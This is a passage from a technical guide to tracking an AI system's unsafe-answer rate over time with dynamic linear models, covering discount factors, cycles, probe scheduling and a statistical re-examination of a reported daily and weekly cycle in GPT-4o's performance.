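The estimate of W is often exactly zero. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component in the Local Level Model*, found that how the estimated ratio behaves depends heavily on how the analyst treats the starting level. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, report a large probability of a zero estimate in a related class of models with slowly changing coefficients. They developed an alternative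 estimator that is equally likely to be too high or too low. When they studied US output per person, maximum likelihood implied that the annual trend growth rate had not changed since the 1950s, whereas the upper range of their alternative estimates implied that it had fallen by 0.9 percentage points.

For monitoring, a zero estimate is a particularly bad mistake. The filter averages all past readings equally, so its gain is only 1% after 100 days and keeps falling. The stated margin of error also shrinks, so the chart shows a steady level with a narrow margin whether or not the system is drifting. A zero estimate from a few months of data is weak evidence that the level is constant, and the operator should replace it with a small positive value chosen by judgement.

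Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, measured how much such errors affect the estimated state. They simulated series of 100 readings at a wide range of noise levels, with a state that tends to return to a fixed mean. In 29.6% of the simulations, the error in the state was at least 50% larger with estimated parameters than with the true ones. Fixing the noise at its true value reduced this share to 5.0%. The local-level model did better, but some of its variance estimates were still on the boundary when the standard deviation of the noise was ten times that of the daily step. This ratio is 5.5 in the running example.

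V can also be estimated near zero, and the estimated level then follows every reading. Auger-Méthé and colleagues had this problem when separating polar bears' own movement from the drift of sea ice. For three of 15 bears, the estimated error in the ice data was close to zero, although these bears had used much the same ice as the others. The estimates of voluntary movement for these three, a stand-in for energy use, were at the high end of the range.

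An operator with a probe set is better placed than an ecologist, because the number of prompts gives an approximate V in advance. Running the set twice on the same day can refine it. Half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates V without involving W, because the level is practically the same in both. Thirty such days would give V with a standard error of about 26%. However, the difference misses any noise that both runs share, such as a grader fault that lasts all day.

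### Discount factors

A discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, avoids specifying W directly. Each night, the analyst divides the variance of the estimate by δ:

Rₜ = Cₜ₋₁/δ.

With δ at 0.9, for example, the variance grows by 11% overnight. The implied evolution variance is R − C, or C(1 − δ)/δ. In *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series*, West (2019) describes discount factors as standard for setting these models' evolution variances.

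In the local-level model, δ gives the steady gain immediately. The inverse of a variance is called the precision, and the precisions of independent estimates add when they are combined. After the update, the precision of the level estimate is therefore

1/Cₜ = δ/Cₜ₋₁ + 1/V.

When C stops changing, this becomes (1 − δ)/C = 1/V, so C = (1 − δ)V. The gain A is C/V, so A = 1 − δ. In the running example δ is 0.833, so the weight on a reading is multiplied by 0.833 with each day of age.

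Petris and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.99 as the usual range for the discount factor. In the local-level model this means steady gains between 0.1 and 0.01, so the running example discounts old readings faster than most applications do. At 0.99, the implied overnight step is only about 0.01 points, and a reading's weight takes 69 days to fall by half.

The analyst can also compare several discount factors by their forecast errors. On the Lake Superior data, Petris and colleagues obtained mean squared forecast errors of 21.5 with δ at 1.0, 19.9 at 0.9, 20.3 at 0.8 and 21.0 at 0.7. The best of these values, 0.9, is close to the δ of 0.893 implied by the maximum-likelihood fit, which has a gain of 0.107. But the error at 0.9 was less than 2% below the error at 0.8, so the comparison is stronger evidence against a constant level (δ of 1.0) than for one moderate rate of change over another. West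 warns that a model with good one-step forecasts can do poorly at longer horizons, so an operator who cares about next month's level should score forecasts made a month ahead.

If δ is fixed, changing the number of prompts in a daily probe also changes the assumption about drift. If the operator raises the number of prompts to 1,600, V falls to 0.30 and the gain should rise to 0.31, because each reading is more reliable. A fixed δ keeps the gain at 0.167 and lowers the implied W from 0.04 to 0.01. The operator would have to reduce δ to 0.69 to keep the same assumption about drift.

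Discounting also causes problems when there is a long gap in the readings. Dividing the level's variance by δ every night makes it grow exponentially, and after 30 missing days the standard deviation would reach 7 points. If W is held at its last implied value instead, the standard deviation reaches 1.2 points. Analysts usually hold W fixed for forecasts several days ahead as well.

Models with several components often need a separate discount, δ, for each. Suppose the state includes a weekly cycle and the operator applies a δ of 0.833 to everything. Information about Mondays arrives once a week, and only 28% of it is retained until the next Monday, so the estimated Monday effect is based on the equivalent of about 1.4 Mondays. If the operator raises δ to 0.99 for the cycle, 93% is retained and the estimate is based on about 15 Mondays, while the level can stay at 0.833. In matrix form, the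 operator divides each component's block of the variance matrix GCG′ by that component's δ.

### When the noise exceeds the formula

Noise shared by all of a day's answers, such as that from an inconsistent grader, raises V above the binomial value of 1.19. An analyst who fixes the ratio W/V can estimate V from the filter's forecast errors.

Petris and colleagues derive the calculation from a prior distribution for 1/V. The analyst starts with a guess for V, here called S, and decides how many days of data the guess is worth, n. Let q be the forecast variance divided by V, which is 1.20 in the running example. After each reading, n increases by one and the estimate becomes

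Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + (eₜ²/q − Sₜ₋₁)/nₜ.

If the initial guess of 1.19 is given the weight of 20 days of data, a forecast error of 2 points raises the estimate S to 1.29. If the errors stay larger than the binomial formula implies, S settles at a higher value and all the intervals widen. The distributions for the level and the next reading become Student's t distributions, whose tails are heavier than the normal curve's to allow for the uncertainty about V.

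The margin of error now responds to bad forecasts, unlike in the basic filter. With the same starting guess, a reading of 15% when the forecast was 5% would raise S to 5.1 and the standard deviation of the level from 0.45 to 0.92 points. But the gain would stay at 0.167, because W rises in proportion to V. If the level has moved, this method treats much of the movement as noise, and the estimate catches up no faster. The analyst can also discount old information about V, which allows the noise to change, for example when a new grader is less consistent.

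### Uneven movement and self-adjusting gains

A constant W assumes that the level is equally likely to move every night. Suppose instead that it jumps by 2 points on one night in 100 and otherwise stays still. The average squared overnight movement is then 4/100, so a fitted W would be near 0.04. That is far too small for the night of the jump and far too large for the other 99, when it makes the estimate wander by a third of a point even though the level is still.

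One response is to let the gain change. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives the local-level model a signal-to-noise ratio that varies over time, so that old data lose weight faster in some periods than in others. Lillo, Livieri and Palmari (2026), in *Online Learning of Scale Parameters in Score-Driven Filters*, adjust the gain directly after each reading. In the local-level case their rule follows from the next forecast error, which is

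eₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − mₜ₋₁ − Aeₜ.

The derivative of ½eₜ₊₁² with respect to A is −eₜeₜ₊₁. To reduce the squared error, the rule therefore raises the gain when two consecutive errors have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. With a step size of 0.01, errors of 2.0 and 1.5 points on consecutive days raise the gain from 0.167 to 0.197.

Lillo and colleagues tested such rules on 256 simulated series from a local-level model whose evolution variance changed over time. A filter that knew the correct gain each day had a typical error of 0.629 in its estimate of the level, where the noise had a standard deviation of 1. The best constant gain had an error of 0.733, and the best self-adjusting gain 0.688, closing somewhat less than half the gap. Periods of fast movement pulled the best constant gain up to 0.54, although the correct gain averaged only 0.40, much as a single jump inflates W.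 These results probably overstate the adaptive rules' accuracy somewhat, because the researchers tuned the settings on the same series used for scoring.

In a second test, the level switched between two values every 250 steps, again with a noise standard deviation of 1. When the values differed by 3, the error was 0.424 with a constant gain and 0.320 with the best adaptive rule. When they differed by 1, the errors were 0.239 and 0.231. With no switches, the constant gain had an error of 0.030 and the same adaptive rule 0.033, while a version without a firm upper limit on the gain had 0.044. For the operator with 400 prompts, a difference of 1 corresponds to a jump of about 1.1 percentage points. An adaptive gain would bring almost no benefit for jumps of that size but would help considerably for jumps of 3 points.

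The upper limit on the gain matters more on real data. Lillo and colleagues forecast a daily volatility measure for 12 stock indices, and the adaptive rule with a bounded gain had a lower average loss than the constant gain on 11 of them, mostly by small margins. On the Toronto index, the adaptive rule with only a loose numerical cap hit that cap on 2.1% of days. Its average loss was 14.75, compared with 1.64 for the constant gain, and 91% of its total loss came from the worst 3.6% of days. An operator who tries a self-adjusting gain on a safety metric should keep it within a narrow range, perhaps 0.05 to 0.5, so that a few faulty readings can't dominate the estimate.

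## Modelling daily and weekly cycles

The local-level model treats every change in the readings as either noise or movement of the level. Some changes might instead follow a daily or weekly schedule. The people using a system on a weekday afternoon may differ from those using it on a Sunday night, and measurements of GPT-4o offer some evidence on whether a model's own behaviour also depends on when it is used. A DLM represents such a pattern with a cycle component, cₜ, which has two standard forms.

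### Seasonal effects

The more direct form gives each part of the cycle its own effect. A weekly cycle in daily readings has seven effects, and Monday's reading is the level plus the Monday effect plus noise. The effects must sum to zero over the week. Otherwise the operator could add a point to the level, subtract a point from every effect and get the same fit. Oakley gives four quarterly values of 1, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which are equivalent to a level of 1.1 and effects of −0.1, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1.

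Because of the zero sum, any six of the daily effects determine the seventh. The state therefore needs only the latest six, and the model computes each new effect from them:

cₜ = −(cₜ₋₁ + cₜ₋₂ + … + cₜ₋₆) + ωₜ.

In matrix form, the first row of G contains six entries of −1, and the other rows move the stored effects down one place. If the evolution variance is zero, the same pattern repeats every week. Otherwise ωₜ changes the pattern one effect at a time. In *Seasonality and unobserved components models*, Harvey (2006) usually prefers a version by Harrison and Stevens in which all seven effects move every day. Each effect takes an independent random step, minus the average of the seven steps, so the effects still sum to zero.

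### Harmonics

The other form builds the cycle from sine and cosine waves. If a cycle lasts L time steps, its harmonic number j is

a cos(2πjt/L) + b sin(2πjt/L),

which completes j waves per cycle. For a daily cycle in hourly readings, L is 24, so the first harmonic has a period of 24 hours, the second 12 hours and the third 8 hours. Each wave averages zero over the day, which satisfies the zero-sum rule automatically.

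To put a harmonic into a DLM, the analyst stores two numbers in the state. The first, c, is the harmonic's current contribution to the reading. The second, c*, is the same wave a quarter of a period later, and the model needs it to tell whether the wave is rising or falling. With λ = 2πj/L, the two numbers evolve as

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ cos λ + c*ₜ₋₁ sin λ + ωₜ

c*ₜ = −cₜ₋₁ sin λ + c*ₜ₋₁ cos λ + ω*ₜ.

This harmonic's block of G is therefore the 2×2 rotation matrix

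H = [cos λ, sin λ; −sin λ, cos λ],

where the semicolon separates the rows, and its block of F is (1, 0). Multiplying by H turns the point (c, c*) through the angle λ around a circle. For the first daily harmonic, λ is 15 degrees. A wave at its peak of 0.5 percentage points has the state (0.5, 0). One hour later the state is (0.483, −0.129), after six hours it is (0, −0.5), and after 24 hours it is back at (0.5, 0).

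The radius of the circle is the wave's amplitude, √(c² + c*²), and the point's angle gives the phase, or the timing of the peak. Rotation alone leaves the amplitude unchanged. The errors ωₜ and ω*ₜ push the point in a random direction. The inward or outward part of this push changes the amplitude, and the part along the circle moves the peak earlier or later.

Suppose the errors in each number add up to a standard deviation of 0.02 points over one day, and so 0.11 points over 30 days. A wave that began with an amplitude of 0.5 points would then typically have an amplitude between 0.4 and 0.6 after 30 days, and its peak would be about 50 minutes earlier or later. Forecasts repeat the latest amplitude and phase.

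Some analysts keep a and b as the state and put the sines and cosines in F, which then changes every hour. *Composable Models for Online Bayesian Analysis of Streaming Data* (2016) uses this form, in which the amplitude is √(a² + b²). Harvey notes that letting a and b take random steps is equivalent to adding errors to the rotation. Each harmonic can have its own evolution variance, but in Harvey's experience a shared variance usually fits almost as well. A model with all the harmonics and a shared variance is the same as Harrison and Stevens's version with seasonal effects.

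### How many terms to keep

An unrestricted daily pattern in hourly readings has 24 effects but only 23 free parameters, because the effects must sum to zero. The full set of 12 harmonics also has 23 parameters. The first 11 harmonics each have a sine and a cosine, and the twelfth has only a cosine because its sine is zero at every whole hour. An unrestricted weekly pattern has 168 hourly effects and 167 free parameters, which correspond to 83 sine-cosine pairs and a single cosine.

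Few metrics need every harmonic. A smooth pattern consists mostly of slow waves, so the analyst can keep the first few harmonics and drop the rest. In *A Triginometric Seasonal Component Model and its Application to Time Series*, Kitagawa (2024) chooses the number of terms that minimizes the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is minus twice the log-likelihood plus twice the number of parameters. For monthly carbon dioxide readings from Japan, 7 of the 11 possible terms gave the lowest AIC. US employment in the food industry has a less smooth yearly pattern and needed all 11.

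OTexts' *Complex seasonality*, part of an online forecasting textbook, warns that an information criterion closely related to the AIC tends to select too many harmonics when cycles are long, and chooses the number by judgement instead. Extra harmonics can also harm forecasts. In *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts* (2021), a model of daily drug overdoses forecast heroin overdoses better at longer horizons without five yearly harmonics than with them.

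A few harmonics fit a sharp peak poorly. For example, if a nightly maintenance job raises the unsafe rate by 1 point between 2 and 3 a.m. and has no effect at other times, the spike is spread evenly over all the harmonics, and the first three reproduce only a quarter of its height. Harvey suggests periodic splines for such patterns. These are smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces, and the analyst can place more of the joins near the peak. If the operator knows when the job runs, a single effect for that hour is simpler.

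### Different patterns on weekdays and weekends

Adding a daily cycle to a weekly cycle of seven daily effects gives every day the same hourly pattern and lets only the overall level differ between days. But the daily swing might be large on weekdays and almost absent at weekends. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the hour depends on the day.

A product of two waves shows how harmonics can represent it. The first daily harmonic completes seven waves a week, so it is also the seventh harmonic of the 168-hour week. If its amplitude rises and falls once a week, the model has to multiply it by the first weekly harmonic:

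cos(2π·7t/168) × cos(2πt/168) = ½ cos(2π·6t/168) + ½ cos(2π·8t/168).

The result is two waves, with periods of 168/6 = 28 hours and 168/8 = 21 hours. Both are harmonics of the week, although neither period looks like part of a daily or weekly routine. In general, multiplying daily harmonic j by weekly harmonic k gives waves that complete 7j − k and 7j + k cycles a week. These are always whole numbers, so a sum of weekly harmonics can represent every interaction between the hour and the day.

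For example, suppose the daily wave has an amplitude of 0.5 points on weekdays and 0.1 at weekends. Its average amplitude over the week is 0.39 points. The 28-hour and 21-hour waves each have an amplitude of 0.10 points, and the next pair, at 33.6 and 18.7 hours, each have an amplitude of 0.06. Reproducing the abrupt switch at midnight on Friday takes many more small waves.

Kitagawa fitted daily and weekly cycles to 2,568 hourly readings of electricity use in Tokyo. A model with only a daily cycle gave every day the same shape, although weekends clearly differed. Adding weekly terms reduced the AIC from −18,370 to −18,672, with the minimum at 16 terms. The combined cycle had a lower level and a smaller daily swing at weekends. With only four or six weekly terms, the details of the pattern changed but the estimated trend was much the same. An operator who mainly wants to track the level may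 therefore need only a few weekly terms.

When a model includes both cycles, the analyst must leave out the weekly harmonics that are multiples of seven. The daily cycle already contains them, and the data can't determine how to divide one wave between two identical terms. In a textbook example from OTexts, a bank's call centre works five days a week, so the fifth weekly harmonic is the same as the first daily one. With ten daily and five weekly harmonics, the model has 20 daily coefficients but only eight weekly ones, because the fifth weekly harmonic is left out. Software such as statsmodels, the Python library used in *Seasonality in time series data*, lets the user set the period and number of harmonics for each cycle.

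The analyst can instead group similar days. Harvey describes a model with one effect for all weekdays, one for Saturday and one for Sunday. Five times the weekday effect plus the other two must equal zero, which leaves two free parameters instead of six. Grouping also works for daily shapes. A model with two harmonics for weekdays, two for weekends and a difference in average height has nine parameters, and it switches between the two shapes exactly at midnight. The analyst can treat public holidays as Sundays.

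### When to run the probes

The timing of the probe runs determines which cycles the operator can see. Suppose that the operator in the running example sends all 400 prompts at hour h each day. On day n the time is t = h + 24n, and the daily wave contributes

cos(2π(h + 24n)/24) = cos(2πh/24),

which is the same every day. The cycle becomes a constant bias. If the unsafe rate averages 5.0% over the day but is 0.5 points higher at 9 a.m., a 9 a.m. probe will track a level of 5.5%.

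A constant bias doesn't hide drift, but moving the run's start time changes the bias and can produce a false step change. If the daily cycle has an amplitude of 0.5 points, moving the run from the peak to six hours after it lowers the readings by 0.5 points. Even a one-hour shift, such as when the clocks change, can move them by up to 0.13 points. A real change in the daily cycle would also look like a change in the level.

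Runs at slightly irregular hours cause a worse problem. Suppose that each run takes an hour and the scheduler starts the next one 24 hours after it finishes. The runs are then 25 hours apart, and the daily wave contributes

cos(2π·25n/24) = cos(2πn + 2πn/24) = cos(2πn/24).

Each run falls one hour later in the daily cycle than the last, so the readings trace one full wave in 24 runs, or 25 days. Engineers call this aliasing. With an amplitude of 0.5 points, the readings rise by one point over 12.5 days and then fall again. The filter in the running example, with its gain of 0.167, keeps 57% of the wave's amplitude, so the estimated level rises by almost 0.6 points although the average behaviour of the system hasn't changed.

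A smaller daily delay produces a slower false wave. If each run takes ten minutes, the interval is 24 hours and 10 minutes, and each cycle of the wave lasts 145 days. The readings can then rise by 0.4 points a month for more than two months, which is easy to mistake for real drift.

Climate scientists have the same problem with satellites. The University of Reading explains that a satellite's orbit drifts, so it passes over each place at a gradually changing local time, and the daily temperature cycle then produces spurious trends. The weather satellite NOAA-11 crossed the equator at about 1:30 p.m. local time in 1989, but at about 5 p.m. by the end of 1994.

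One way to remove the false wave is to choose the start time at random each day. This turns a daily wave with an amplitude of 0.5 points into extra noise with a variance of 0.5²/2, or 0.125. In the running example, V rises only slightly, from 1.19 to 1.31.

Spreading the prompts over the day is better still. Four runs of 100 prompts, six hours apart, cancel the first three daily harmonics in the day's average. The fourth harmonic has a period of six hours, so every run samples it at the same point in its cycle and it still adds a constant bias. With 24 hourly runs of 16 or 17 prompts, the average cancels nearly all of any daily pattern. The operator should reshuffle the prompts among the hours each day, because if the hardest ones always ran at 9 a.m., their difficulty would look like a daily cycle.

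### How much data a cycle needs

Hourly runs also let the operator estimate the daily cycle. The estimate has to combine many days because a single hour's rate is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points for 17 prompts.

Suppose that the operator scores N answers, spread evenly over the day, and fits one harmonic to them. Each answer yᵢ is 100 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, which gives a mean in percentage points. The least-squares estimate of the cosine coefficient is

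â = (2/N) Σ yᵢ cos(2πtᵢ/24).

At a 5% rate, one answer has a variance of 475 squared points. The squares of the cosines sum to N/2, so the variance of the estimate is

(4/N²) × (N/2) × 475 = 950/N.

For a standard error of 0.25 points, the operator needs 950/0.25² = 15,200 answers, which takes 38 days at 400 prompts a day. The sine coefficient has the same standard error. Even spacing also makes the harmonics orthogonal, so adding or removing one doesn't change the estimates of the others.

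These figures assume that the noise is at its upper limit. If only 40 of the 400 prompts ever fail, and each of those fails half the time, about 8,000 answers would be enough, provided that every prompt appears equally often at each hour.

A standard error of 0.25 points is still large for this purpose. A fitted amplitude can't be negative, so noise alone always produces some apparent cycle. With 15,200 answers and no real cycle, the fitted amplitude would average 0.31 points and would exceed 0.61 points in 5% of cases. With 0.61 as the threshold, the operator has only about a 40% chance of detecting a real cycle with an amplitude of 0.5. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 36,600 answers, or three months of probes. Testing all 12 daily harmonics at the 5% level would also give a 46% chance of at least one false detection.

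A pattern with more parameters needs proportionally more data. For a model with k free parameters, the average variance of the estimated cycle at a given hour is 475k/N. The table gives the square root of this variance for N = 15,200 answers.

| Cycle model | Free parameters | Typical error at a given hour (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One daily harmonic | 2 | 0.25 |
| Two daily harmonics | 4 | 0.35 |
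| Two harmonics each for weekdays and weekends | 9 | 0.53 |
| Unrestricted daily pattern | 23 | 0.85 |
| Unrestricted patterns for weekdays and weekends | 47 | 1.21 |
| Unrestricted weekly pattern | 167 | 2.28 |

The errors in the last three rows are larger than a half-point cycle. Estimating an unrestricted weekly pattern as precisely as one harmonic would take 84 times as many answers, or almost nine years of probes.

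This assumes that the cycle stays fixed. If the operator lets it change, old data lose weight and the error stops shrinking. With a daily discount factor of 0.99 for the cycle, the estimate uses the equivalent of 100 days of data, and the standard error of a coefficient settles at 0.15 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, it uses the equivalent of ten days, and the standard error is 0.49 points, about as large as the cycle.

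A test for a fixed cycle can also miss one that fades. Harvey examines Spanish interest rates from 1977 to 2001, which had a fairly strong quarterly pattern until the mid-1980s and almost none by the end. A test that assumed constant quarterly effects was not significant (p = 0.19). The preferred form of a test that also allows for changing effects was significant at the 5% level, with a statistic of 4.64 or 3.89, depending on a technical setting, both above the threshold of 3.46.

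### When cycle and level absorb each other's movement

The zero-sum rule fixes the average of the cycle, but a change in the cycle can still show up as a change in the estimated level. If the model has no weekly component, the level follows part of any weekly wave, and a more flexible level follows more of it. The filter passes on 21% of a seven-day wave with a gain of 0.167 and 73% with a gain of 0.59.

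A flexible cycle can also hide a real step change. Suppose the level rises by 1 point on a Thursday and stays there. By Sunday, the operator has seen three normal days followed by four high ones. These readings fit a 1-point rise in the level, but they also fit a rise of only 0.57 points, with the effects for Thursday to Sunday up by 0.43 points and those for Monday to Wednesday down by 0.57. These changes in the effects sum to zero, so the rule allows them. The next three readings, from Monday to Wednesday, can separate the two explanations, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.63 points, so it may take several weeks to tell which is right.

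Slow cycles are especially hard to distinguish from drift. A yearly wave with an amplitude of 1 point rises by up to half a point in a month, which is as fast as the gradual drift an operator might want to detect. In a few months of data, the two look the same. OTexts suggests that with only 180 days of data, the analyst may leave out a yearly cycle. Any yearly movement in a safety metric would then appear as drift.

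One sudden change in a cycle can distort the estimated variances for the whole series. Harvey fitted a model to quarterly numbers of marriages in the UK. Until the end of 1968, couples could claim a tax allowance for the full tax year in which they married, which encouraged weddings in the first quarter. When the rule ended, many weddings moved to the second quarter. Without terms for this change, the estimated standard deviations were zero for the noise and 2.69 for the cycle's movement. After Harvey added them, the estimates were 2.42 and 1.36, and the standard deviation of the forecast errors fell from 7.91 to 5.66. The estimate for the level's movement barely changed, so in this case the extra movement in the cycle had come from noise rather than drift.

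In other series, the estimated trend depends on which other components the model includes. Kitagawa decomposed the sales of US hardware wholesalers in two ways. The standard model, with a trend, a cycle and noise, gave a wiggly trend. Adding a component for temporary departures that fade over time made the trend almost a straight line. The second model had the lower AIC. An analyst who had seen only the first might have tried to explain movements in the trend that the second attributes to temporary effects.

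An operator can limit the confusion by giving the cycle a much higher discount factor than the level and by checking whether the estimated level looks similar when the model omits the cycle. Spreading the probes evenly over 24 hours removes the problem for the daily cycle, because the cycle then almost cancels out in the day's average. Seven-day averages do the same for a weekly cycle but delay detection of a step change by several days.

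## Does model behaviour follow the clock? The GPT-4o study

If the prompts are fixed, a daily or weekly cycle in the results would have to come from the system or the grader. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) report such a cycle for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*.

GPT-4o answered the same question every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, ten times on each occasion. The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and concerned two batteries and two light bulbs. It listed four statements about how long the bulbs would stay lit and asked which were correct. Only the last was. Each statement that the model judged correctly earned a quarter of a point, so a reply that selected the right statement and one wrong one scored 0.75. The model version, the prompts and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness, which was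 1) stayed the same throughout. A program scored the selected options, so the grading could not drift.

A technical fault left nine of the 702 planned time points without data, and the researchers filled these gaps with the overall mean. The other 693 produced 6,930 answers with a mean score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260. A straight line fitted to the series changed by about 0.014 over the whole period, which was not significant (p = 0.303).

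To look for cycles, Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores at each time point and computed a power spectrum, which shows how strongly a series varies at each frequency. They cut the series into overlapping segments of 175 readings, or about 22 days, and averaged the segments' spectra. They then shuffled the readings 1,000 times, which destroys any cycle, and recomputed the spectrum each time. They counted a frequency as significant if its power exceeded the 95th percentile of the power in the shuffled data at that frequency, and six peaks met this threshold.

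| Period | Power (squared score) | Explanation given by Tschisgale and Wulff |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | Weekly cycle |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | Weekly cycle, blurred by limited resolution |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | Daily cycle that varies over the week |
| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | Daily cycle that varies over the week |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | Second daily harmonic, varying over the week |
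| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | Third daily harmonic, varying over the week |

The six powers add up to 0.001392, which is 20.3% of the variance of the averaged scores. Tschisgale and Wulff conclude that periodic patterns account for about a fifth of the variation. When they added the six waves together, the combined curve had a range of 0.139, or about 14 points on a 100-point scale.

Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as the cause. Demand for chatbots peaks in working hours and falls at night and at weekends. To keep replies fast at busy times, a provider might shorten prompts or send some requests to a compressed version of the model, and either could lower the quality of the answers. Tschisgale and Wulff present this as speculation and urge caution, noting that users in different time zones, multiple data centres and automatic scaling could all smooth out the swings in load.

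The study measures accuracy on only one physics question, and another question might show a different pattern or none. Even if the cycle is real, a model that makes more physics errors at busy times will not necessarily give more unsafe answers.

### Ten noisy answers at a time

Tschisgale and Wulff don't compare the variation in their series with the variation that random answers would produce, but their published figures are enough to do so. One answer has a standard deviation of 0.260, so its variance is 0.0676. If the ten answers at a time point are independent, their mean has a variance of

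0.0676/10 = 0.00676,

and a standard deviation of 0.0822. The observed standard deviation of the means was 0.0829, which gives a variance of 0.00687. (The reported powers imply nearly the same figure: 0.001392/0.203 = 0.00686.) Sampling noise alone therefore accounts for about 98% of the variance, leaving very little for a cycle to explain.

If the periodic terms had the claimed variance of 0.00139, the noise in a single answer would have a variance of 0.0676 − 0.0014 = 0.0662. The means of ten answers should then have a variance of 0.00662 + 0.00139 = 0.00801, or a standard deviation of 0.0895. The observed variance is about two and a half standard errors lower, so the published numbers are hard to reconcile with a cycle that explains a fifth of the variation.

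The scores of the individual answers would allow a more direct check. An analyst could compute the variance within each group of ten, which no slow cycle can affect, then average these variances, divide by ten, and compare the result with the variance of the group means. The study appears to have no published replication.

### Six peaks among 88 frequencies

If sampling noise explains nearly everything, the six significant peaks are likely a result of testing many frequencies. A segment of 175 readings gives a spectrum with 88 frequencies, including zero. When the series is pure noise, each frequency has a 5% chance of passing its own threshold, so about four should pass by chance. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass about 27% of the time.

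The height of the peaks also fits noise. Before computing each spectrum, Tschisgale and Wulff applied a Hann window, a set of weights that fade to zero at both ends of the segment. With this window and the usual scaling, noise with variance σ² has an average power of 3σ²/n at each frequency, where n is the length of the segment. Here that is

3 × 0.00687/175 = 0.000118.

The 5% threshold should be about 1.8 times this average, or 0.00021, and the six peaks range from 1.8 to 2.3 times the average. The threshold would have to be about 2.9 times the average to keep the chance of any false peak in the whole spectrum at 5%, and none of the six peaks reaches that level.

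Noise also produces a large figure for explained variance, because the calculation adds up only the frequencies that passed. In pure noise, a frequency that passes has about 2.1 times the average power. With four or five such frequencies, the calculation would attribute about 15% of the variance to periodic terms. With six chance peaks, it would attribute about 21%, which is close to the reported 20.3%. The 14-point range has the same weakness, because waves fitted at the strongest frequencies of a noisy series will sometimes line up and produce a wide swing.

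Tschisgale and Wulff's best argument is that the peaks lie where theory predicts. By the product formula for harmonics, a daily wave whose size varies over the week produces waves with periods of 28 and 21 hours. They found a peak at 21.0 hours, which is an excellent match, but the nearest peak to 28 hours was at 30.9, which is a poor one. They give the periods predicted from the second daily harmonic as 10.6 and 9.2 hours to explain the 9.6-hour peak. The correct values are 24/(2 − 1/7) = 12.9 hours and 24/(2 + 1/7) = 11.2 hours, and the peak isn't close to either.

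A more flexible version of the theory could account for the peak, because a daily pattern that changes freely over the week can produce any whole number of waves per week. But these frequencies are only about three steps apart on the study's frequency grid, so any peak would fall within two steps of one of them, and a match that close is no evidence for the theory.

The missing 24-hour peak is a further problem. Suppose the daily wave has an amplitude of a + b cos(2πt/168), with t in hours. The 24-hour wave then has amplitude a, and the 28-hour and 21-hour waves each have amplitude b/2. These two waves are larger than the 24-hour wave only if b is more than 2a, which makes the daily wave's amplitude negative for part of the week. The hours with the best scores on some days would then have the worst scores on others. Server load might shift its timing at weekends, but it's hard to see why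 its daily pattern would reverse.

The averages by weekday don't fit the load explanation well either. Scores were lowest on Sundays and Mondays and higher from Wednesday to Saturday, although load should be light on Sundays. The averages by hour fit somewhat better, since scores were generally lower between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m. in Germany, which is afternoon and evening in New York.

Tschisgale and Wulff also average the scores for each of the 56 combinations of weekday and hour. Wednesday at 9 a.m. had the best average and Tuesday at 3 a.m. the worst. Each combination contains only about 125 answers, so its average has a standard error of 0.023. If there were no real differences between the combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the 56 averages would typically be about 0.11.

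### The cycles that remain possible

None of this shows that GPT-4o had no cycle. Let s² be the variance of any real movement in the model's expected score. The variance of single answers includes all of s², and so does the variance of the means, but averaging ten answers divides the noise by ten. Subtracting a tenth of the first from the second leaves 0.9s², so

s² = (0.00687 − 0.00676)/0.9 = 0.00012,

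which gives s = 0.011. A variance estimated from about 700 readings has a standard error of about 5%, or 0.00037 here. The true s could therefore be zero or as high as roughly 0.03, which is 3 percentage points.

That limit covers all movement, including drift. A single steady wave has to be smaller, because one with a standard deviation of 0.03 would produce a peak with a power of about 0.0009, more than three times the tallest peak in the spectrum.

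A standard deviation of 3 points would be very large for a safety metric that averages 5%, so a limit this loose gives an operator little reassurance. But the study suggests that any daily cycle is small compared with the noise in a few answers.

### Load can change answers without anyone intending it

At least one provider denies adjusting quality to demand. Users complained about the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, during the GPT-4o study. On 9 September, Anthropic's status report *Model output quality* (2025) attributed the problems to software faults and denied that the company intentionally degraded quality because of demand. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes a later post by the company: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." According to InfoQ (2025), heavy load caused none of the faults.

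This is a company's account of its own conduct, and it concerns Claude rather than GPT-4o. If it is accurate, it rules out deliberate measures such as switching to a compressed model at busy times, but not unintended side effects of load.

Heavier use of a system can change how its calculations are rounded. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, which grows when more people are using the system. The batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and therefore the rounding.

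The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero, so the model always took the most likely next word. The model still gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, or word pieces. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers used calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

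Most prompts are less sensitive at any single step. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most likely next token for 1.0% of prompts.

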